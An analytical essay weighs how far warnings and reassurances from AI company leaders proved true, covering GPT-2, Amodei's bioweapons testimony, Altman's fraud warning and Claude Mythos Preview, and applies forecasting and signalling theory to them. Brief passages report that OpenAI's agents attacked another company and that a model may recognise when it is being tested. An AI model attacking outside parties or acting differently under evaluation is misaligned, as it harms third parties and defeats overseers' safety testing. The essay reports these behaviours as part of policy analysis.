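Earlier warnings from AI companies also lacked resolution criteria, so anyone who scores them has to add criteria afterwards. The oldest warning considered here is in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced the language model GPT-2 and explained why OpenAI would not yet release it in full. Amodei warned a US Senate subcommittee about biological weapons on 25 July 2023, in the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023). On 22 July 2025, Altman warned a banking conference of a wave of fraud, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). Both men signed an open letter to US legislators in June 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*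 (2026).

The table labels a warning "borne out" or "not borne out" if people who disagree about AI should still be able to agree on that verdict. It labels all other warnings "cannot be told."

| Warning | Date | Period | What would make it true | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: people may use language models for "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale" | Feb 2019 | None given | Narrow reading: large-scale misuse of GPT-2 | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of it by November 2019 | Cannot be told |
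| The same words | Feb 2019 | None given | Broad reading: large-scale misuse of any language model | Students used ChatGPT to cheat from its first weeks | Borne out |
| Amodei: AI may become "much better at science and engineering" | July 2023 | To July 2026 | Large gains on hard technical tasks | Olympiad gold, and most code at leading AI companies | Borne out |
| Amodei: AI may supply the expert knowledge that attackers lack | July 2023 | To July 2026 | Models match specialists on practical laboratory questions | A model matched the best team of virologists in April 2025 | Borne out |
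| Amodei: AI may fill in "all the missing pieces" | July 2023 | To July 2026 | Models make beginners far more successful in a laboratory | No clear gain with mid-2025 models | Not borne out by 2025, cannot be told for 2026 |
| Amodei: "many more actors" could carry out attacks | July 2023 | To July 2026 | More groups able to attack | No publicly known attack, but such attacks are very rare | Cannot be told |
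| Altman: "a significant impending fraud crisis" | July 2025 | "Very, very soon" | A steep rise in losses to AI impersonation | No agreed starting level | Cannot be told |
| Altman: models' biological and hacking skills are "a very big thing coming" | July 2025 | None given | A model skilled enough for its developer to hold it back | Anthropic held one back over hacking in April 2026 | Borne out for hacking, cannot be told for biology |
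| Open letter: a "real possibility" that knowledge barriers will "meaningfully erode" | June 2026 | None given | Models make beginners far more successful in a laboratory | Too early | Not scored |

### Amodei's testimony of 2023

Amodei based his warning on six months of research that Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. He told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that isn't in textbooks or on Google, and that the models of 2023 could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". He expected later models to supply the rest. Anthropic shared the details only in private briefings, so outsiders can't check how much of this knowledge the 2023 models could supply.

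Amodei's testimony shows how he extrapolated. He measured the power of an AI system roughly by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. He estimated that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these estimates imply that power grows between about 5.7-fold (2 × √2 × 2) and 20-fold (5 × 2 × 2) a year, or about 180-fold to 8,000-fold over three years.

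Even the lower figure is a good reason to expect much better models. But Amodei didn't say how much more power a model would need to fill in the missing pieces, so the calculation gives no particular reason to expect a model to do so in 2026 rather than 2024 or 2030.

The warning also exists in more than one version. In his written statement, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" in two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". His spoken summary, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), leaves out this condition, and Fox News quoted the spoken version. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had read the statements in advance, opened the hearing by saying that several witnesses put the worst biological dangers two years away and that it might be less. The written version is the fairest one to score, since Amodei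 had time to choose its words. It contains four claims, and the period for all of them ended on 25 July 2026.

The part of the warning about knowledge has held up well. OpenAI's o3 matched the top team on the virology test three months before the two-year mark. By June 2026, even Sayash Kapoor, who doubts that better models will lead to sudden harm, had signed a letter stating that AI outperforms virologists with doctorates on technical questions in their own fields. "All the missing pieces" is a stronger claim than a test can support, because a test covers only the problems its writers thought of.

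Amodei warned that AI could greatly increase the number of people with the "technical capability" for a large-scale attack within two to three years. The best evidence is the laboratory trial with novices, which found no clear benefit from using models. It took place in the summer of 2025, just as the two-year mark passed, so it counts against the early end of his range. Models improved for another year, and no comparable trial had tested the newer ones by the deadline. Scientists from neighbouring fields might also have benefited more than novices did.

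Amodei could reply that companies did introduce guardrails. Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened theirs by the time Transformer published *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*, which predicts that careless or open-source developers will release models with none. Guardrails may explain a lack of attacks, but they can't explain the trial's result, because the participants used models without the usual safety filters, the condition Amodei had described.

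As of July 2026, nobody had publicly reported a large-scale biological attack that relied on AI. Amodei hadn't predicted one, and we can learn little from its absence because such attacks are so rare. Biological agents account for only 0.02% of past terrorist attacks, according to a medical study cited in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

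The open letter of June 2026, which Amodei signed seven weeks before the three years in his warning ended, is further evidence about the claim that AI would fill in every gap. It calls the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and describes the erosion of knowledge barriers as a future possibility. That wording would be strange if the signatories believed that models already supplied everything an attacker lacked. But a letter with dozens of signatories has to be worded cautiously, so it may understate what Amodei himself believed.

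Amodei correctly predicted how quickly models would acquire specialist knowledge, but the evidence doesn't yet show that he was right about what people could do with that knowledge.

Amodei also made a broader forecast in the testimony that is easier to check. He expected AI to become much better at science and engineering by mid-2026, and it did. Programming is the clearest example. In his June 2026 essay, he writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. "Most" could mean anywhere from 51% to 99%, and he is describing his own industry, but the companies could publish the exact share. He had also said that AI systems might help produce "extraordinary insights" across many sciences, which is too vague to score.

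### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. On subjects that were common in that text, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing.

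OpenAI therefore released a much smaller version in February 2019, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. It said it wasn't sure this was the right decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), on the website of the research group fast.ai, made a case for releasing the model but left open whether OpenAI should have done so.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Until that day the public had used only the smaller versions, and how people used those could not show what they would do with the largest. The statement is therefore weak support for the common view that the episode was a false alarm.

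Misuse would also have been hard to notice. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that, in one study, 72% of a group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. The researchers had picked which of GPT-2's articles to show, as a propagandist would. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If it was equally accurate on human writing, and 1,000 of 100,000 articles came from GPT-2, it would correctly flag 950 of those and wrongly flag 4,950 written by people. About five out of six flagged articles would therefore be human-written. OpenAI thought a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

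OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 may not have prevented much misuse. Within six months, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company Nvidia had trained a version over five times as large. A well-funded propaganda agency could presumably have done the same. The delay did more to keep the model from people who lacked the money or skill to build one, but OpenAI was also least likely to detect misuse by these people.

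OpenAI's warning came true if it is read broadly, as applying to "large language models" in general, the term OpenAI used. Altman told the banking conference that ChatGPT's first really enthusiastic users, in December 2022, were students cheating on their finals and papers. This was deceptive writing at scale, though not one of the four misuses OpenAI listed. The broad warning deserves only a little credit, because almost any popular misuse of any later model would have fulfilled it.

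### A fraud crisis with no starting point

Altman warned about fraud in reply to a question from Michelle Bowman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He said some financial institutions still let customers move large sums after speaking a phrase, although AI can now imitate their voices. He called this "a crazy thing to still be doing" and expected video calls to become just as easy to fake.

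Nine days later, in *I'm a cybersecurity CEO who advises over 9,000 agencies and Sam Altman is wrong*, Haywood Talcove (2025) replied that the crisis had already arrived. Talcove has a stake in the issue because he runs a business that works with government agencies to prevent fraud, but his objection shows why the warning is so hard to check. Neither man said how much fraud makes a crisis, so it's hard to tell whether it began before July 2025, which would make Altman's warning late, or afterwards, which would make it right.

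To check Altman's warning about fraud, banks would have to count losses from fraud that used cloned voices and faces in the year before the warning and the year after, using the same method. Total fraud losses wouldn't be enough, because they also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Altman's claim that AI has "fully defeated" voice authentication is much easier to check, because any bank that relies on voice authentication could hire someone to attack its own system.

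At the same conference, Altman said that models' biological and hacking skills were becoming "quite significant" and that the world wasn't taking the warnings seriously. Nine months later, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills too dangerous for general release, so he was right that hacking skills would soon become a serious concern. He most feared that an adversary of the United States would obtain superintelligence first and attack the power grid or financial system before anyone else had AI good enough to defend them. He gave no date for either warning.

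### The letter of June 2026

The open letter had 69 signatories, including the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security. The signatories asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify customers and keep records. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily.

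The letter is too recent to judge, and it gives no date by which knowledge barriers should erode and no measure of how much. The laboratory test suggested earlier for Amodei's June warning, with a deadline in 2028, would also be a good way to check the letter's prediction.

The signatories' case for screening doesn't depend on the warning. They write that scientists and governments have recognised the case for decades, whatever one thinks of AI. This helps explain how Kapoor and Amodei could sign the same document. Kapoor's signature is good evidence that he supports screening, but much weaker evidence that he expects AI to cause biological attacks.

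Retellings have already made the warning stronger, as they did with Amodei's in 2023. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Fortune* article had the executives warning that AI "is making it too easy" to create bioweapons, but they had described this as a possibility. Ossoff (2026), a senator who had attended the 2023 hearing, quoted the letter accurately when he wrote to the White House science office three weeks later. Anyone who assesses the warning in 2028 should use the original text, since a critic could easily refute the headline without refuting the letter.

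### Reassurances

The same documents also contain reassurances about the risks.

| Reassurance | Date | Period | What would make it true | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: "no strong evidence of misuse so far" | Nov 2019 | Feb to Nov 2019 | Hardly any misuse of the released versions of GPT-2 | OpenAI found little, but detection was poor | Cannot be told |
| Amodei: safeguards "to ensure our currently deployed AI system is not misused" for biological harm | July 2023 | While Claude 2 was Anthropic's current model | Nobody gets such help from Claude 2 | No publicly known case, but the model was unreliable anyway | Cannot be told |
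| Altman: OpenAI has been able to "go through these risks carefully and manage them" | July 2025 | Up to then | Few serious failures among OpenAI's customers | He gave no figures | Cannot be told |

None of the three held up better than the warnings. OpenAI's statement is probably accurate about what the company had seen, and OpenAI added that it couldn't be aware of every threat. But readers could easily take the statement to mean that nobody was misusing GPT-2, which OpenAI couldn't have known.

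Amodei's reassurance was about Claude 2, which he said could supply only some of the missing steps. If nobody used it to make a weapon, its safeguards may have worked, or it may have been too weak to help. Altman was speaking about false answers and about attackers who trick a model into revealing a user's private information. He said that GPT-3 made things up in 0.1% of its answers or fewer, whereas academics had guessed half. The rate depends heavily on what people ask, and he didn't name a test.

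All three statements describe the present or the past, so later events can't easily refute them. Like a warning, a reassurance needs a deadline if people are to check it. In November 2019, for example, OpenAI could have predicted that no major social network would trace a campaign of more than 1,000 fake accounts to GPT-2 before the end of 2020.

### How independent forecasters did

Forecasters who don't run AI companies have also made large errors. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025. AI won gold, so their Brier score was (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and given the result about 22 times the probability theirs did. Altman told the bankers that even a few years earlier, most people in the field would have said "absolutely not" to the prospect of Olympiad gold.

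*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* reports that in 2021 the users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. By 2022 their forecast had moved to 2037, and by 2023 to 2033. This 16-year shift in two years suggests that they had badly underestimated how fast AI was improving.

However, Yudkowsky and Soares chose these examples to show that experts underestimate AI. A good forecaster who gives 43 independent events a 2.3% chance each should expect about one to happen, and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. To judge the superforecasters fairly, we would also need their other forecasts, including those about advances that never came.

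In 2023 Amodei said that models might have the missing specialist knowledge in biology by 2025 or 2026. In 2025 the median forecaster in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey still expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. The two forecasts aren't about exactly the same thing, but Amodei's was much closer to what happened. Forecasters made the opposite mistake about the laboratory trial, expecting too much of the models.

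Amodei's error, if it was one, resembles theirs in that he too seems to have overestimated how quickly people would gain skill from a model's knowledge. Unlike him, they also underestimated how quickly the model would acquire that knowledge.

### A small and unusual sample

These verdicts are too few to show how often warnings from AI companies come true. If five warnings had clear outcomes and three were right, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from about 15% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether such warnings are usually right.

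The warnings aren't independent of one another either. Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement before he left to found Anthropic, and he later gave the Senate testimony and signed the 2026 letter. Altman gave the fraud warning and signed the same letter. The table therefore reflects the views of two people more than those of the industry, and the claims taken from a single testimony aren't independent forecasts.

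People remember some warnings better than others, which distorts the sample further. If executives issue 100 warnings and 20 come true, their true success rate is 20%. But if people remember half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, they will remember ten successes and eight failures, an apparent rate of 56%. If they instead remember half of the failures, because those are embarrassing, and a tenth of the successes, the apparent rate will be about 5%.

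A fairer study would collect every public statement about misuse that the heads of several AI companies made in a given year, including the dull ones and the reassurances. One group would remove the speakers' names and write criteria for judging whether each statement came true, without looking up what happened. A second group would then score the outcomes. Many of the statements would probably be too vague to score, and the percentage of such statements from each company would be worth publishing.

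## How much weight to give a warning from an industry figure

A good track record is the best reason to believe a speaker, but too few warnings from AI companies have been scored to establish one. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to judge experts: the arguments that rival experts give, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Someone who can't follow the arguments can still notice which expert answers the other's objections.

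Arguments are less useful than usual for judging an industry figure's warning, because companies keep much of their evidence private. Credentials don't help much either, since eminent researchers are on both sides. Readers can mainly go by the speakers' interests and whether those who agree reached their views independently.

### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Leaders of AI companies see models and test results long before the public does, so their warnings may contain information that no outsider has.

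Insiders may also gain from exaggerating the danger, because a model that sounds dangerously powerful can attract buyers, and strict rules may burden a company's rivals. But they may gain from playing the danger down too, because public alarm can lead to regulation and lawsuits. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A chief executive's warnings could help the plaintiffs prove that the company knew of the danger.

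An AI company may profit most from saying that its model is extremely powerful but safe in the company's hands. Listeners should therefore judge a company leader's claims about the model's abilities separately from claims about the company's control over it.

### Marketing and Mythos Preview

Critics accused Anthropic of sending this message when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells shelters for $100 million. Anthropic had in fact offered its partners free use of its models, though free access is also a good way to win customers.

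In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sums up the routine as "Scare, hype, release". He thinks it began with GPT-2, and he points out that several people behind the 2019 announcement now work at Anthropic. The same sequence would occur if developers held a model back until they knew more about it and then released it. In an interview, *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier also called the fear about Claude Mythos mostly "marketing hype", because he thought many smaller models were just as capable.

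Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, called the drama "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX's *‘Mythos Drama’*. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders believe what they say but are mistaken. Proof of their sincerity would therefore answer Altman's and Marcus's accusations but not his.

Outsiders can check part of this without access to the model. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to compare what a company claims with what it tested. Three of the claims about Mythos Preview show how this works.

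| Claim | What Anthropic tested or checked | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| The model found thousands of serious flaws | People had reviewed about 198 of the findings | Well, if the 198 were a random sample |
| It can attack the Firefox browser | It fully exploited the browser's JavaScript engine in 72.4% of attempts, or about 4% without two unusually easy flaws | Poorly, if the claim is about flaws in general |
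| It found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a very secure operating system | The search cost almost $20,000, and the flaw lets an attacker crash a computer | Well, but a crash is much less than control of the machine |

Most of these figures come from *Anthropic* (2026), a survey of the sceptics by the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Marcus adds in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the testers had turned off the sandbox, the barrier that normally separates a browser from the rest of the computer. The test therefore shows that the model can do one difficult part of an attack, but not that it could take over an ordinary user's machine.

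Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also objected that the announcement included no independent comparisons and left unclear how much people had helped the model, according to Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?*. The technology writer Om Malik complained in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) that Anthropic had named its model after a kind of story that people receive rather than verify. His complaint is weaker than Khlaaf's, because Anthropic also published 244 pages of test results. The UK's AI Security Institute later tested the model, which partly answers Khlaaf's objection.

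Some of the timing looks suspicious. On 1 June, eight weeks after unveiling Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for a share sale. Planet Earth and Beyond's *Claude Mythos Probably Isn't What You Think It Is* adds that customers had been complaining about Claude Code and that its source code had just leaked. However, when a company spends months preparing to sell shares and releases a new model every few weeks, almost any announcement will come at a convenient time.

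Defenders of Anthropic reply that companies seldom win business customers by telling them a product is dangerous. Marcus himself praised the company's restraint. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, called the related efforts "a big deal" and warned that open-weight models could have the same abilities within months. Cisco also took the danger seriously, but it was one of Anthropic's partners.

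The critics have interests too. Altman runs a rival company, which classed its own model Astra as Critical in hacking less than five months after the Mythos Preview announcement. Sceptics often cite the start-up AISLE's results with small open models. AISLE sells AI tools for finding flaws and would have less to offer if only the largest models could find them.

### Rules that suit the speaker

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics of AI companies use the term more loosely, for any company's use of safety to shape the market in its favour. According to Ta Nea, the security blog Flying Penguin called Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, regulatory capture disguised as self-restraint. David Sacks, a technology investor, has accused Anthropic of a history of "scare tactics".

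Large companies can gain from regulation because compliance often costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing law costs every developer $20 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would spend less than 0.1% of that on compliance. A start-up with annual revenue of $40 million would spend half.

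Amodei's proposals in his June 2026 essay don't fit this pattern very well. He wants independent testers to examine only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, so most start-ups would be exempt. The government could block any model, including one of Anthropic's, that posed an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. He also asks for protection against political favouritism. Such a law could still hurt a rival that had just grown large enough to fall under it, or a developer of open-weight models, which can't be recalled after release.

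Even a self-interested company may support a good rule. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. The bootleggers' profits were a reason to examine the law's details, but they didn't show whether people should drink on Sundays. Legislators can accept a company's general case for testing while asking someone else to set the threshold and choose the testers.

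### What a warning does to a probability

How far a warning should change a listener's mind depends on its likelihood ratio. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a listener thinks some danger has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. An industry leader would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 40% of the time if it were not, perhaps because warnings attract investors. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a warning raises the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of about 18%. The numbers here and in the table below are invented.

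| Evidence | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning that costs the speaker nothing | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| A warning that costs the speaker a lot | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| Three leaders repeating the same information | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| The same three leaders, wrongly treated as independent | 51% | 6.4% | 8 | 47% |
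| A reassurance that costs the speaker nothing | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 7% |
| A reassurance that costs the speaker a lot | 5% | 50% | 0.1 | 1% |

Treating the three leaders as independent sources is a serious mistake, because it makes a rumour that all three have heard look nearly as strong as an action that required a sacrifice. Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed even if he had been wrong. A second leader's agreement does add evidence if he has run his own tests on his own model, or if he would gain from disagreeing. Altman's endorsement in September of Amodei's call for a slower pace counted for a little more than an ally's would have, because Altman had mocked Anthropic's warnings in April. But both men lead companies that could benefit from the same rules, and they may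 have been reacting to the same incidents.

How often a person warns also matters. A leader might warn 95% of the time when a danger is real and 90% of the time when it is not. If a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, a warning from this leader should raise that estimate only to about 10.5%, while silence should lower it to about 5%. Listeners tend to ignore people who warn about everything, but they should take it into account when such a person doesn't warn.

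### When talk is cheap

Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that take no effort or money to make and that nobody can check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a danger is rated between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The speaker knows the value, and listeners want to react in proportion to it. The speaker always wants a reaction five points stronger, because he or she gains from alarm. If listeners believed exact numbers, the speaker would add five to each, so listeners cannot take them at face value.

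The speaker can still be believed about broad categories. The most informative arrangement has three, with "low" for 0 to 13, "medium" for 13 to 47 and "high" for 47 to 100. Listeners react to the middle of each range, which is about 7, 30 and 73. A speaker who knows that the danger is 13 would like a reaction of 18, which is halfway between 7 and 30, so he gains nothing by saying "medium" instead of "low". The categories get wider towards the top, where exaggeration is most tempting, and "high" covers more than half the scale. If the speaker wants a reaction at least 25 points too strong, listeners can learn nothing from what he says.

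This describes words like "serious" and "substantial" well. In the model, though, listeners know exactly how biased the speaker is. With AI leaders, they can't even be sure of the direction of the bias, since the same person may want to impress investors and also calm regulators.

An action that requires a sacrifice can be better evidence of what someone believes than a warning alone. Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a degree can show an employer that someone is able even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that the degree is easier for able people to get. However large the sacrifice, the action is evidence of a belief only if it is less worthwhile for someone who doesn't hold that belief than for someone who does.

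It is hard for a company worth over a trillion dollars to show that it believes its own warning by delaying a model. Suppose a delay costs Anthropic $1 billion in lost sales. Anthropic might accept that loss because it believes the model could cause a disaster, or it might not believe this and delay the model for the publicity. Its November share sale valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. If the publicity raised that value by only 0.1%, the company's owners would gain $1.5 billion.

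### Four actions with a price

Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview, so its decision is better evidence of danger than a speech would be. But it may also have lacked the computing power to serve the public, or wanted publicity or time to finish the product. Planet Earth and Beyond mentions an OpenAI memo describing Anthropic as short of computing power, though a competitor is hardly a neutral source. If, to use invented figures again, Anthropic would withhold a dangerous model 60% of the time and a harmless one 20% of the time for one of these other reasons, the likelihood ratio is 3. That raises the listener's probability from 10% to 25%. If the reason was a shortage of computing power, Anthropic would probably release the model generally as soon as it had more chips, whether or not safeguards had improved, so the circumstances of a later release can help distinguish the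 explanations.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Idle researchers and chips are expensive, and a pause attracts fewer customers than a mysterious new model. But OpenAI had just learned that its agents had attacked another company. It had to repair its systems whatever it thought of the wider danger, and it may have wanted to show legislators and courts that it was taking the matter seriously. The pause is good evidence that OpenAI considered its controls inadequate at the time, but weaker evidence that criminals will soon be able to cause a disaster with its models.

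Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month that Amodei called for slower progress. The release is weak evidence of whether he believes his warning, though it seems hypocritical. He was asking the industry to slow down together, and a company that expects its rivals to continue may see no benefit in stopping alone.

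Jacob Coxon gave up shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of them would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports the interview). They would have vested around November, the month of the stock market launch. Mills contrasts him with researchers who left Google over safety after years of work, presumably with their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning that both companies were "gambling with our lives" seems unlikely to raise the price of those shares.

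Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right. His warning was also mainly about AI escaping human control rather than about misuse. He admitted that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. This makes his account more credible, since a person trying to damage the company would have left it out, but it means that he was predicting future failures more than reporting past ones. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. That is an awkward admission for an employee to make, but the two men worked at the same company and probably saw much of the same evidence, so they don't count as two independent witnesses.

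A resignation can also seem more surprising than it is, because the public hears about the one person who left and not about everyone who stayed. Suppose the leading companies have 5,000 technical employees and one in a thousand would resign in alarm during a given year even if there were no danger. There would be five such resignations a year on average, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. A listener would then learn almost nothing about the danger from a single resignation, even if it cost the employee a fortune, but would learn much more from thirty, since that many would be very unlikely if there were no danger.

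The fourth case is Anthropic's warning to investors. The share prospectus it published in October devoted 93 of 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which sold shares in June, devoted 38 of its prospectus's more than 250 pages to them. An article on the website The State of AI argues that warnings had previously been a low-risk way for Anthropic to distinguish itself from competitors, whereas a prospectus makes the company legally liable for what it tells investors.

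Liability makes the warning more serious, but it mainly discourages companies from leaving risks out. Investors can sue over an omitted risk and are much less likely to sue because a listed disaster never happened, so lawyers have good reason to include remote dangers. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, Anthropic describes the dangers largely as threats to its business, such as a public backlash after an accident at another company. The prospectus is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers would not call such risks impossible, but it doesn't estimate how likely they are.

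Some of Anthropic's narrower admissions are more informative. The company acknowledged that a model may recognise a test, and that this significantly limits what it can learn about the model's safety. This is a real problem rather than one invented for legal protection, and it weakens the company's claims to have tested its models well.

The warnings didn't deter investors, who bought the shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78. The shares then opened 34% higher. This doesn't show that investors thought the warnings were false, because shareholders can lose only what they invested, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a disaster. An investor who expects the world to end also has no good way to profit from it.

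### Reassurances

On the day of the launch, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The promise required nothing of Anthropic that day and set no test for confidence. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Khlaaf described that change as the end of a "veneer of safety". Another explanation is that a pause by one company achieves little if its competitors carry on. Either way, a similar promise deserves little weight when it comes from a company that will need revenue to pay for about $518 billion in commitments for computing and related infrastructure.

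A sceptic's reassurance needs the same scrutiny as a warning. LeCun lost nothing by dismissing Mythos Preview in a short post, and he will lose little if he is wrong. Hutchins, the researcher who helped stop the WannaCry computer virus in 2017, gave a more useful reassurance. He pointed to the cost of the OpenBSD search and argued that defenders can spend far more on AI than criminals can. Others can check both claims, and the cost will no longer be reassuring if it falls to $200.

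An insurer that offered cheap cover for AI disasters would lose a lot of money if the danger were real, so its offer would be strong reassurance and could deserve the likelihood ratio of 0.1 in the last row of the table. Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, may lack the money or expertise to cover such losses. This means the most convincing kind of reassurance is missing, but it doesn't prove that a disaster is likely, because insurers also avoid risks they can't calculate.

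Spending is also harder to fake than a promise. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for Anthropic's AI research went to safety work, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That figure is hard to interpret because it covers only one week and much safety work needs people more than chips. If every company published its figure each quarter, outsiders could see whether it rose when leaders sounded worried and fell when they said everything was under control.

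### Acting before anyone can check

People often have to decide what to do before they know whether a warning is right. A simple rule is that a precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the loss that the precaution would avoid if it is, and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a delay would avoid $10 billion in losses. If it costs $500 million, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 5%. The listener who started at 10% should support it without any warning from a chief executive. If the delay costs $1.5 billion, p must exceed 15%, and the cheap warning that raised 10% to 18% changes the decision. At $3 billion, only the costly warning does.

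Governments can avoid much of the argument about whom to trust by starting with precautions that make sense even if the lower estimate of the probability is right, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA.

The rule works badly when the possible loss is enormous. If each of eight billion lives is worth $10 million, human extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing it would then justify spending $80 billion. Nobody can distinguish one in a million from one in a billion by judgement alone, so anyone who describes a large enough catastrophe could justify almost any expense. In such cases it's better to require some evidence that the probability isn't negligible before multiplying it by the loss.

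The rule also doesn't account for who bears each cost. In the first example, delaying costs the company $500 million and saves society $10 billion. If the company would bear only 1% of that loss, delaying would save it at most $100 million, so a company that cared only about money would never delay, even if it were certain of the danger. This is the best argument for deciding by law whether a company must delay.

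Precautions can also do harm. A hospital without access to the best model may miss a flaw that a criminal then exploits, and a careful company that slows down may let a careless one take the lead. Both effects reduce L, and if they are large enough, the precaution does more harm than good.

### Commitments that wait for a result

People who disagree about the probability can still decide now what to do if a certain test result appears. Karnofsky (2024) calls such plans if-then commitments in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or delay the model. Karnofsky has a personal interest, because he is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.

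He reserves such commitments for dangers that could plausibly cause over $100 billion in damage, or are substantially likely to cause over $10 billion. The dangers must also need safeguards that are too difficult to build at the last minute. Fraud might not qualify, since early cases could lead banks to improve their defences before losses became extreme. For each capability he wants a "limit eval", the hardest practical test that someone could run within about a year. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task that is as difficult as making a weapon. Developers can use tests that are easier to run in the meantime, provided that a model that fails one would certainly fail the limit eval. He argues that if a model passes the limit eval, people should assume a strong possibility that it is dangerous.

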